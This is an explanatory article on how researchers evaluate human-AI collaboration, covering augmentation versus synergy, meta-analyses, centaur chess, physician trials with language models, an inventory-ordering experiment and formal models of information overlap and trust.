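# How human-AI collaboration is evaluated: joint decisions, interpretation, creation and discovery

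## What is compared when people work with AI

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a single result, such as a diagnosis, an interpretation of an interview or a short story. For example, a radiologist may examine a scan alongside a program's assessment of it. Researchers in computer science, psychology, medicine and management evaluate such collaboration mainly through experiments that compare the quality of the joint result with the quality of what the person or the AI system produces alone. Their conclusions depend heavily on which of those two baselines they measure, and on whether anyone can establish what a good result would have been.

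### The three conditions

A complete experiment has three conditions. In the person-alone condition, people do the task unaided. In the AI-alone condition, the system does the same task and nobody intervenes. In the joint condition, people do the task with the system.

In an invented example, the task is to sort 100 insurance claims into honest and fraudulent ones. People working alone sort 70 correctly, the AI system alone sorts 80, and people working with the system sort 75. The system helped the people, but the insurer would have had five more claims sorted correctly by using the system alone.

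Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two comparisons separate names. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The insurance example is augmentation without synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, write both as differences, where P stands for performance, H for the human, A for the AI and H+A for the pair:

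- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

The "max" term is the higher of the two solo scores, so synergy is negative when a pair scores below its stronger member. Experiments have found both positive and negative synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which the task changed but the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same. The pair did worse than the AI alone on fake hotel reviews but better than either member alone on photographs of birds.

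| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Joint | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims (invented) | 70% | 80% | 75% | +5 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Many papers use the word complementarity for synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as a joint error smaller than either solo error. They point out that a poor judge and a poor system can meet this definition and still perform poorly together. The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort it took.

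Which comparison matters depends on the choice at hand. If law, ethics or safety rules out leaving a task to a machine, the realistic alternative to the pair is the unaided person, and augmentation is the relevant measure. If the machine could do the job by itself, only synergy justifies the person's time on grounds of performance. Yet most experiments cannot speak to synergy at all, because the experimenters never ran the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects of generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 of those effects came with an AI-alone score. (In that subset the pairs fell short of their better member on average, although across the whole collection they beat unaided people.)

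Some outcomes have no AI-alone score, even in principle. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe four elite grandmasters who studied chess concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero, and then played test positions better than before. Such a study can measure what the grandmasters learned but not what the program would have learned by itself, so it can establish augmentation and nothing stronger.

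### What counts as a better result

The insurance example depends on someone knowing which claims were fraudulent. Experimenters call such an independently established right answer ground truth, and they score judgements against it. A biopsy can supply it for a scan, and a court record can supply it for a forecast of reoffending. Decisions of this kind, in which people choose among a fixed set of options, are the main subject of the older literature and made up about 85% of the effects that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for 2020 to mid-2023.

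The correct answer is usually known only after the decision. Ferrario and colleagues stress that nobody can compute synergy at the moment of decision, since anyone who already had the right answer would not need the AI's prediction. A finding of synergy therefore describes past cases, and it may no longer hold after the developer updates the system or users change their habits. An accuracy score also treats all errors alike, although a rare mistake in radiology or bail decisions can do enormous harm. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a hospital or a court might reasonably keep people involved to catch a few such mistakes, even where the AI alone is more accurate on average.

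Interpretation is harder to score. A researcher sorting interview answers into themes, or a lawyer reading an ambiguous clause, can be plainly wrong on some points, such as whether the speaker mentioned money. On other points, two careful readers may differ without either being mistaken. Experimenters then have to use a substitute for ground truth, commonly an expert's reading or agreement among several trained readers. Agreement does not show that a reading is correct, and a score based on it will penalise a perceptive minority view along with a careless one.

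Creative tasks, such as producing a story, a design or an advertisement, have no right answer, so experimenters ask raters to judge the product. Raters can score an AI's unaided story as easily as a person's, so all three conditions remain possible. The meaning of a score depends on who the raters are and what they are told to look for. A pair could do well on polish and badly on originality, and whether the collaboration had succeeded would then depend on which scale the experimenter chose.

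### What the person does in the loop

People often describe collaborative systems as having a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers very different amounts of human work. In the smallest role, the person only approves or vetoes the system's actions. For example, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that automated laboratories should need explicit human authorisation for hazardous or irreversible steps, and the person who gives it may contribute nothing else.

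More commonly, the system gives advice and the person decides, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Ferrario and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advice-taking. In the first, the person has to choose either their own answer or the AI's. In the second, the person and the AI exchange information over several rounds and can reach an answer that neither proposed at the start. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic system might start with different diagnoses and settle on a third.

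A team can also assign separate parts of the task to the person and the AI beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments of this kind among the 106 in their review. Open conversation with a chatbot is less structured, and the person may ask questions, supply facts the system lacked, object, and request another draft. A result from one of these arrangements may not hold for another, and much of the early evidence comes from people who accepted or rejected a recommendation on a screen.

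### Study designs and basic statistics

In a between-subjects study, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one condition. This makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce is evidence that the condition caused it. The drawback is that people vary a great deal, so it can take hundreds of participants to detect a modest effect.

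In a within-subjects study, the same people work both with and without the AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the noise caused by differences between people, but what they learn in one condition can affect how they work in the next. Someone who has just seen the AI solve ten cases may approach the eleventh differently when working alone. Experimenters limit this by varying the order of the conditions and using new cases in each.

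Neither design shows how a pair reached its score. If the 75 correct claims in the insurance example came from people who would have got 70 right alone, the AI may have led them to correct five wrong answers and make no new errors, or to correct fifteen and make ten new errors. An answer-first design can distinguish these cases because the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) bases its whole analysis on records of this type, which must include the person's unaided judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and the truth for every case. The design is somewhat less realistic, however. Having to commit may make people think harder than they otherwise would or cling to their first answer, and in many workplaces the AI's output is on the screen from the beginning.

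A field trial makes the comparison during real work, where decisions have consequences. It can show whether a gain persists under time pressure and in routine use, and if the organisers randomise, it supports causal conclusions as a laboratory experiment does. Field trials tend to lack an AI-only baseline, since few organisations will let an AI system handle live cases alone.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size. The usual one here is Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of two conditions divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If scores in the insurance example typically fell about 10 points from the average, the pair's five-point gain over the unaided person would give a g of roughly 0.5, which by convention counts as medium. A 95% confidence interval is a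 range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. For augmentation, Vaccaro and colleagues report in *AutoAnalysis* a g of 0.53 with an interval from 0.45 to 0.61. The whole interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the average gain. They also warn that a common scale does not make a gain in speed worth the same as an equal gain in accuracy or creative quality.

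### Origins

The practice of comparing human judgement with a mechanical procedure is older than the computer industry. The review *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts how the American psychologist Paul Meehl made this comparison central to applied psychology with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the comparison is set up. A clinician and a statistical rule use the same information to answer a question with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The clinician combines the information informally, using experience and intuition, while the rule uses a fixed calculation based on past cases.

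One of Meehl's examples dated from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors for parole candidates in Illinois, including age and whether the man had held a job, scored each factor 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared a simple cut-off at ten factors with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the rule. Predictions that a man would violate parole were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the rule. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule gave a prediction for every man.

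Later reviews had similar results. Recht cites a review of 136 predictions in which mechanical methods were clearly better than clinicians in 46% of cases, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

Meehl also supplied the best-known objection. Suppose a statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Any sensible person would predict that he will stay at home, while the table still gives 90% because it doesn't account for injuries. Meehl granted that clinicians might notice such things, but insisted on counting how often their exceptions turned out to be right.

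Recht thinks this insistence settles the contest in advance. Suppose a group of people look identical in the data and 80% of them keep parole. Predicting that all of them will keep it is right 80% of the time, and a clinician who makes exceptions without further information can only expect to do worse. If the future resembles the past and performance is judged on average, a good statistical rule is close to unbeatable on the information it uses. A person can improve on it by using information it lacks, such as the broken leg. Campagner and colleagues formalize this as the condition that there must be some cases in which the person is right and the algorithm is wrong.

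Meehl compared only two of the three conditions, the person and the rule. Letting the person overrule the rule because of a fact it doesn't account for, such as a broken leg, creates the joint condition, but the person may also fail to overrule the rule when it is wrong. Research on automation bias studies people who follow a machine's incorrect output even though their own judgement was sound. Campagner and colleagues associate the bias with cases where the person's first answer was right, the AI's was wrong, and the final decision was wrong.

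The most public test of the joint condition was in chess. In 1998, the year after he lost to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program during the game. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the idea was "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". Freestyle tournaments followed, open to any mixture of people and programs, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs. Kasparov recalls in the same essay, in a passage quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)*, that two American amateurs with three computers won a 2005 event against grandmasters who had chess programs of their own. He credits the amateurs' better way of working with the machines.

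The centaurs' lead over engines is less clear than the legend suggests. Shoresh (2024) states in *Modeling the Centaur* that the freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested the quality of their moves, using a stronger engine from 2013 as the judge. He used a pool of performances from those years, half by freestyle teams and half by engines alone. When the performances were ranked by how often their moves matched the judge's choice, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places, but their average error per move was slightly higher than the engines'.

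Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through conventional, centaur and engine chess tournaments. In engine tournaments, the engine plays alone and people only choose and tune it. In conventional games, players rated about 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) had a roughly 22 percentage point greater chance of winning. That advantage nearly disappeared in the centaur and engine tournaments. Skill at working with engines predicted results there, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. Players were not randomly assigned to formats, but the same people appear in all three, so differences in who took part cannot easily explain the contrast.

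Then chess engines improved. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe how, when the engine's move is nearly always better, a person has few chances to improve on it but as many as before to spoil it. The human partner was often left to choose between programs that disagreed, and according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice too.

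## Whether the pair beats its better member

The broadest evidence on synergy comes from the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it had all three conditions and its authors supplied enough detail to calculate an effect size. Of 5,126 papers, 74 contained qualifying experiments, 106 in total. Many of these experiments tested several versions of the joint condition or used several performance measures, so the review combined 370 effect sizes.

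On average, the pairs did worse than their better member, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The loss against the better member doesn't depend on any single experiment or paper, since the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out any one of them. A preference among journals for positive results is also unlikely to explain the loss, because it would have raised the average. They did find signs of such a preference in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

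Results varied greatly between experiments, and much depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI outperformed people, the pair did much worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. The person usually made the final decision, so someone with poor judgment could overrule a better AI. The bird photographs and hotel reviews described earlier fit this account, but the review can't test it because the experiments didn't randomly assign which partner was better.

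Results also differed by type of task. For decisions, such as spotting deepfakes or diagnosing patients, the average effect was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10), a loss. For creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, it was 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48), but only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from these tasks. Creation tasks had significantly better results than decision tasks, but whether they produce synergy on average remained open. *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press release, made the stronger claim that pairs were often better than either partner at creative work.

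Having the AI explain its answer or display its confidence, two popular remedies, made no detectable difference to synergy.

### Evidence since 2023

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were classifiers and other predictive programs, not the language models that people now use. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find and read papers on generative AI, and almost none of its experiments were in the 2024 review. In the 54 experiments that reported a score for the AI alone, pairs did worse on average than their better member (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, g was −0.20, close to the 2024 review's figure.

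In a newer analysis, synergy was higher in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the job. The 2024 review included only three such experiments, too few to support a conclusion. The newer association is still weak evidence that dividing the work increases synergy, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

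A referee of the 2024 paper expected the losses to continue as AI systems improve, with pairs seldom beating the AI on average scores even where human supervision still prevents rare, serious errors. In comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the referee argued that one partner usually performs better on average, and that researchers favour tasks AI is already good at.

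Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the design of the experiments instead. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that a typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being shown the right answers. Such a participant has little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Only ten of the 74 studies had conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. Synergy averaged 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

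The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30, based on just 24 effect sizes. People may be able to use an explanation only after they have seen which explanations accompany wrong answers. However, none of the 74 studies randomly varied feedback, so the comparison is between different studies with different tasks. Many workplaces also lack feedback after every case.

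### The choice of baseline

"Better than the better member" can mean several things, and a pair can meet one definition but not another. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the pair with whichever partner has the higher average score over all the cases, so in the insurance example the pair has to beat the AI's 80 correct claims.

Suppose the person and the AI are both right on 58 claims, only the person is right on 12, only the AI is right on 22, and both are wrong on the remaining 8. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe, whom researchers call an oracle, would sort 92 claims correctly. A pair that sorts 85 correctly has achieved synergy, but it has missed seven claims that one of its members had right. If the person's 70 correct claims were all among the AI's 80, the oracle's score would fall to 80, and no way of choosing between the two answers could produce synergy. The partners'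 average scores are the same in both versions, so you can't tell from them how much room for improvement there was.

A further choice is whether to compare averages over a group of people or to compare each person with their own best alternative. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, define a complementarity effect (CE) for each:

- population level: CE = average joint score − max{average solo score, AI score}
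- individual level, for person i: CEᵢ = joint score of i − max{solo score of i, AI score}

Suppose one person scores 40 alone and another scores 80, so the human average is 60, and the AI also scores 60. When the two people work with the AI, the weaker one copies it and scores 60, and the stronger one ignores it and scores 80. The average joint score is 70, ten points higher than the human average or the AI alone, so there is synergy at the population level. But neither person scored higher with the AI than both they and the AI scored alone. An employer would still welcome the ten points, but they come from each person correctly choosing whether to follow the AI.

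The experimenter must also decide whether the test cases are the only ones of interest or a sample from a larger set. If they are a sample, the result is uncertain because of which cases were included as well as which people took part. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted experiments only by the variation between participants, although some experiments scored people on 500 different images and others on 15. An experiment with many participants but few cases can therefore appear to estimate performance on new cases more precisely than it does.

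### The inventory experiment

Baek and colleagues tested these distinctions and found one of the clearer recent cases of synergy. In their game, a player decides how many units of a single fashion product to order in each period. Every unit sold earns a profit, every unit left over costs money to store, and unmet demand does not carry over to the next period. The score is the player's profit divided by the profit from serving every customer without ever storing anything, so a score of 1 is practically out of reach.

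Sixty-nine participants in a classroom experiment played up to three rounds, each with a different product and a different form of help:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model alone, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person decides, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person decides, with the formula's and the language model's advice | 0.534 |
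| Language model decides, with occasional guidance from the person | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice scored 0.5338, compared with 0.4842 for the better baseline, a gain of about 10% (p = 0.0001). When the model decided and people could only offer guidance every four periods, the joint score was no better than the model's own. The people who made the final decision seem to have helped by catching things the model missed. In one round, some orders never arrived, and the model sometimes kept counting them as stock in transit. Participants often ordered more than it recommended.

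The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Each participant saw a given product under only one arrangement, so Baek and colleagues could estimate the average CEᵢ but not any one person's. The average was 0.048 for the first product, −0.012 for the second and 0.022 for the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. The mean of the three is about 0.02, less than half the population-level gain of 0.05.

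They also worked out how many people must have gained individually. Call a the higher of a person's solo score and the AI's score, and b the same person's joint score. For any score t, let Fₐ(t) be the share of people whose a is no higher than t, and define F_b(t) in the same way. Then:

share of people with b > a ≥ the largest value of Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)

For example, if 70% of people have an a of 0.5 or less, but only 40% do with the AI, at least 30% must have moved above 0.5. This reasoning requires only the two distributions, which can come from different people. The resulting minimum was 60.5% for the first product, 30.2% for the second and 35.9% for the third. These estimates are rough because each is based on about 20 players per arrangement, and groups that small differ somewhat by chance.

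The experiment has two further limits. Players in the "human alone" baseline already had advice from the ordering formula, so the result concerns what a language model adds to existing software. The statistical test also treated the three products as fixed, so it indicates what would happen if new players managed the same products but gives little evidence about other products.

### Physicians using language models

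Several trials of medical diagnosis have reported all three conditions. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been made public, so the model could not have seen them in training. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

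Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who had access to it.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, since the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts before running the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that physicians may also have clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations. The AI-alone score also depended on human work, because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case. A physician who meets a real patient has to find those facts first.

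A related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, had 92 physicians decide how to care for the patient in each of five cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, and added about two minutes per case.

Some trials published in 2026 have found larger gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them in France. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which accuracy rose from 75% to 85% with one way of working with an AI and to 82%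 with another. In a third trial, by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for those without one. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, however, neither a plain answer from a model nor a list of possible diagnoses improved physicians' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

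Where the AI-alone score is available, it is higher than the joint score:

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% and 82% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the kidney trial, doctors using the AI closed about half of the gap between unaided doctors' performance and the model's.

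Bentegeac and colleagues can partly explain the other half, because doctors in the AI group answered each case before they saw the suggestion. The doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

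A before-and-after comparison of the same records can mislead. The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who worked without AI. Perhaps doctors in the AI group put less effort into an answer they expected to revise, or perhaps the groups differed by chance. In either case, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates the benefit. It is fairer to compare the AI group with the separate control group, but that group had no other reference sources, so the AI's contribution looks larger than it would in an ordinary clinic.

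Reviews of the wider medical literature are consistent with these trials but leave much unsettled. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone in studies with all three conditions. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 clinical studies of language models between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues note that only 19 of the studies using real-world data were randomised trials, and that models beat the human comparison group in only a third of the review's head-to-head comparisons. They add that models won less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. The high AI-alone scores on tidy written cases may therefore overstate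 how well the same systems would do unaided on a ward.

Healthcare researchers also define effectiveness inconsistently across types of task, so two studies that both report an effective collaboration may have measured different things. Most researchers measure short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

### What a synergy score can justify

Some researchers doubt that synergy scores are worth much even when the baseline is sound. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) objects that comparing average performance with and without AI cannot explain why synergy arises. For example, the scores of 74%, 76% and 92% in the trial by Goh and colleagues are compatible with every explanation proposed for them. Ferrario and colleagues add that the theory behind the scores is thin. The usual account is that people and AI systems have different information and abilities, but it doesn't describe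 how the two judgements are compared and merged. The score is also available only after the decision, as noted earlier.

Ferrario and colleagues nevertheless defend a more limited role for synergy. They start from reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis that a doctor reached with an AI system, but can reasonably accept it if this doctor and system, working in this way, usually get such cases right. A record of synergy is evidence that they do, and it suggests that the diagnosis would have been less dependable if either had worked alone.

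Synergy is fallible evidence that a pair is reliable, and a pair can be reliable without it. No pair could beat an AI system that never made a mistake, yet a doctor who always followed that system would be perfectly reliable. Two poor members can also achieve synergy, so Ferrario and colleagues want other evidence as well, such as tests on the relevant kind of patient, training for users, and checks after each software update. One of their examples is a student who uses a free chatbot for mathematics homework and checks its steps against a textbook. The student and the chatbot regularly catch each other's mistakes, which gives a classmate some reason to trust the result. The classmate would have more reason to trust it if someone had tested the chatbot on that kind of mathematics.

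They also propose to set the gain against its cost. If Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better member, c is the cost of the collaboration, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution will accept, then:

net gain = Δ − λc

Suppose a pair makes 17 errors on 100 insurance claims, the better member alone makes 20, and working together takes an extra 60 minutes. If the insurer wants at least one error avoided for every 30 extra minutes, λc is 2 and the net gain is 1. If it wants one for every 15 minutes, λc is 4 and the net gain is −1, so the collaboration isn't worth the time despite its synergy.

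This defence answers the complaint that synergy is measured after the fact, because trust in any process is normally based on its past performance. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about explanation. A good record can justify trust in a pair, but researchers can't tell from the record alone which part of the collaboration produced a gain, or what to repair when the pair does badly. For that, they need more detailed data, such as the 93 answers in the kidney trial that doctors left wrong although the model had given them the right diagnosis.

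## How much the AI adds to what the person already knows

An accurate AI system may add little to the judgement of someone who already has the same evidence. Suppose a program and an experienced claims assessor both assess insurance claims from the same two-page form. A new clerk might learn a lot from the program, but the assessor has already noticed nearly everything that matters in the form. She could learn much more from an equally accurate program that compared each claim with thousands of earlier ones.

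### Value and marginal value

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal, v(S), as the most that the signal could reduce a person's average loss. Loss is any measure of error, such as wrong decisions per 100 cases. Suppose an assessor reviews 100 claims, half of them fraudulent. Someone who knew nothing about the claims would get 50 right by giving the same answer every time. If the best possible use of the AI's output gets 80 right, the output has a value of 30 claims. If the best possible use of the assessor's own information gets 70 right, that information has a value of 20.

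An employer who wants to assist the assessor needs to know the marginal value, which is what the AI's signal A adds to the person's information H:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

If the best possible use of both sources gets 85 claims right, their joint value is 35 and the program's marginal value is 15. If a different program that also scores 80 alone replaced the first, the best possible use of both sources might get 90 right, for a marginal value of 20. Testing each program without the person would not show this difference.

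The AI's marginal value can also be larger than its value alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. If only one signal is available and it is positive, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. In that case, either signal alone is nearly worthless because it never changes the decision. If both flag the patient, the probability rises to 83.1%, so the two signals are very useful together.

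These values assume that the person makes ideal use of the signals. Amin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

actual gain = v(A | H) − penalty for imperfect use

When loss is squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's decision and the best decision available from both signals. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. Improving the AI doesn't necessarily help, because people may make worse use of a more informative signal.

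### Overlap and double-counting

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers work out when the penalty wins for questions with two possible answers. They treat evidence as cues, such as a missing receipt or an inconsistent date. Each cue favours "yes" or "no", weakly or strongly, and any cue may point the wrong way. Some cues are available only to the person, some only to the AI, and some to both.

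The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten details of a claim and the assessor knows nine of them, λ is 0.9.

The person and the AI each add up their cues into a total called a log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the evidence favours "yes", negative when it favours "no", and further from zero when the evidence is stronger. Capability, τ, is the number of cues multiplied by how informative each one is. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, then:

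accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2))

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 0.5 gives 69.1%, and 2 gives 84.1%.

The person then combines the totals, and two features of their behaviour determine how. Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the overlap that they recognise. Trust, β, scales the weight on the AI's total. It is 1 for someone who takes the AI's evidence at face value and lower for someone who discounts it. With the subscripts H and A for the human and the AI, the two weights are:

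- weight on own total = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)
- weight on AI's total = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

At full awareness and full trust, these weights are ideal, and the pair is at least as accurate as either member alone. At zero awareness, the person gives their own total a weight of 1 and the AI's total a weight of β, however much the two overlap. This is correlation neglect: the person treats overlapping evidence as independent and counts it twice, as when someone hears a rumour from two friends and doesn't realise that both read it in the same newspaper.

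For a person with zero awareness, the pair's accuracy is Φ(r), where:

r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A))

The top line is how far the combined total lies, on average, on the correct side of zero. The bottom line is its typical random variation. The term 2βλτ_A arises because a shared cue that happens to be misleading is counted twice in the total.

Suppose an assessor has a capability of 2 (84.1% accuracy alone), the AI has a capability of 0.5 (69.1% alone), and she trusts it fully. With no overlap, r = 2.5/√5 = 1.118, and the pair's accuracy is 86.8%, almost three percentage points higher than hers alone. With an overlap of 0.9, r = 2.5/√6.8 = 0.959, and the pair's accuracy is 83.1%, one point lower than hers alone.

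At an overlap of 0.9, an assessor who fully recognised the overlap would give her own total a weight of 0.97 and the AI's a weight of 0.13, and she would reach 84.2%. The AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to her result, while double-counting would lower it by about one point.

### Three regions

Kong and colleagues compare the pair's r with those of its members to find out who is most accurate at each combination of capability and overlap. The pair beats the unaided person when r² is greater than τ_H/2. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves βτ_A > (β + 2λ − 2)τ_H, so the AI's capability must exceed:

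τ_aug = τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β

If λ is at most 1 − β/2, this threshold is zero or negative, so any AI with some capability helps. At full trust, this holds when the overlap is at most one half.

The pair beats the AI alone when r² is greater than τ_A/2, which simplifies to:

τ_H² + (2β − 1)τ_Hτ_A − 2βλτ_A² > 0

Unless the overlap is zero, the negative last term eventually outweighs the others as the AI's capability grows, so the AI alone is more accurate than the person and AI together beyond some capability τ_auto. At full trust, τ_auto = τ_H(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ).

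The thresholds divide the possibilities into three regions:

- **Impairment:** the AI's capability is below τ_aug, and the unaided person is most accurate.
- **Complementarity:** the AI's capability is between τ_aug and τ_auto, and the pair is most accurate, so there is synergy.
- **Automation:** the AI's capability is above τ_auto, and the AI alone is most accurate.

For the assessor who scores 84.1% alone, trusts the AI fully and neglects the overlap, the boundaries are as follows:

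| Overlap | AI-alone accuracy needed to help her | AI-alone accuracy above which the AI does better by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | anything above 50% | 89.8% |
| 0.7 | 73.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.9 | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Synergy is possible over a wide range of AI accuracy when overlap is 0.5, but the range shrinks to less than four percentage points when overlap is 0.9. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger than the person. Their review didn't measure overlap, though, so it can't confirm that high overlap explains the result.

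Within the impairment region, a stronger AI can make the pair less accurate. At an overlap of 0.9, an AI that scores 58.8% alone lowers the assessor's accuracy from 84.1% to 83.7%, and one that scores 69.1% lowers it to 83.1%. The stronger AI has more cues, but the assessor already has nine in ten of them. At first, the extra double-counting reduces accuracy more than the few new cues improve it.

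Some undertrust can protect her. If she gives the 69.1% AI half of full weight, accuracy rises from 83.1% to 83.9%, and at a fifth of full weight it is 84.2%, about as good as ideal use. She still doesn't recognise the overlap, but a smaller weight limits the damage. The same caution is costly when the AI is strong and has more to add. With an overlap of 0.5 and an AI that scores 89.0% alone, full trust gives 89.4% and a quarter of full trust gives 87.2%. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI and the task. (From an experiment with quiz questions, Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave a chatbot's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight.)

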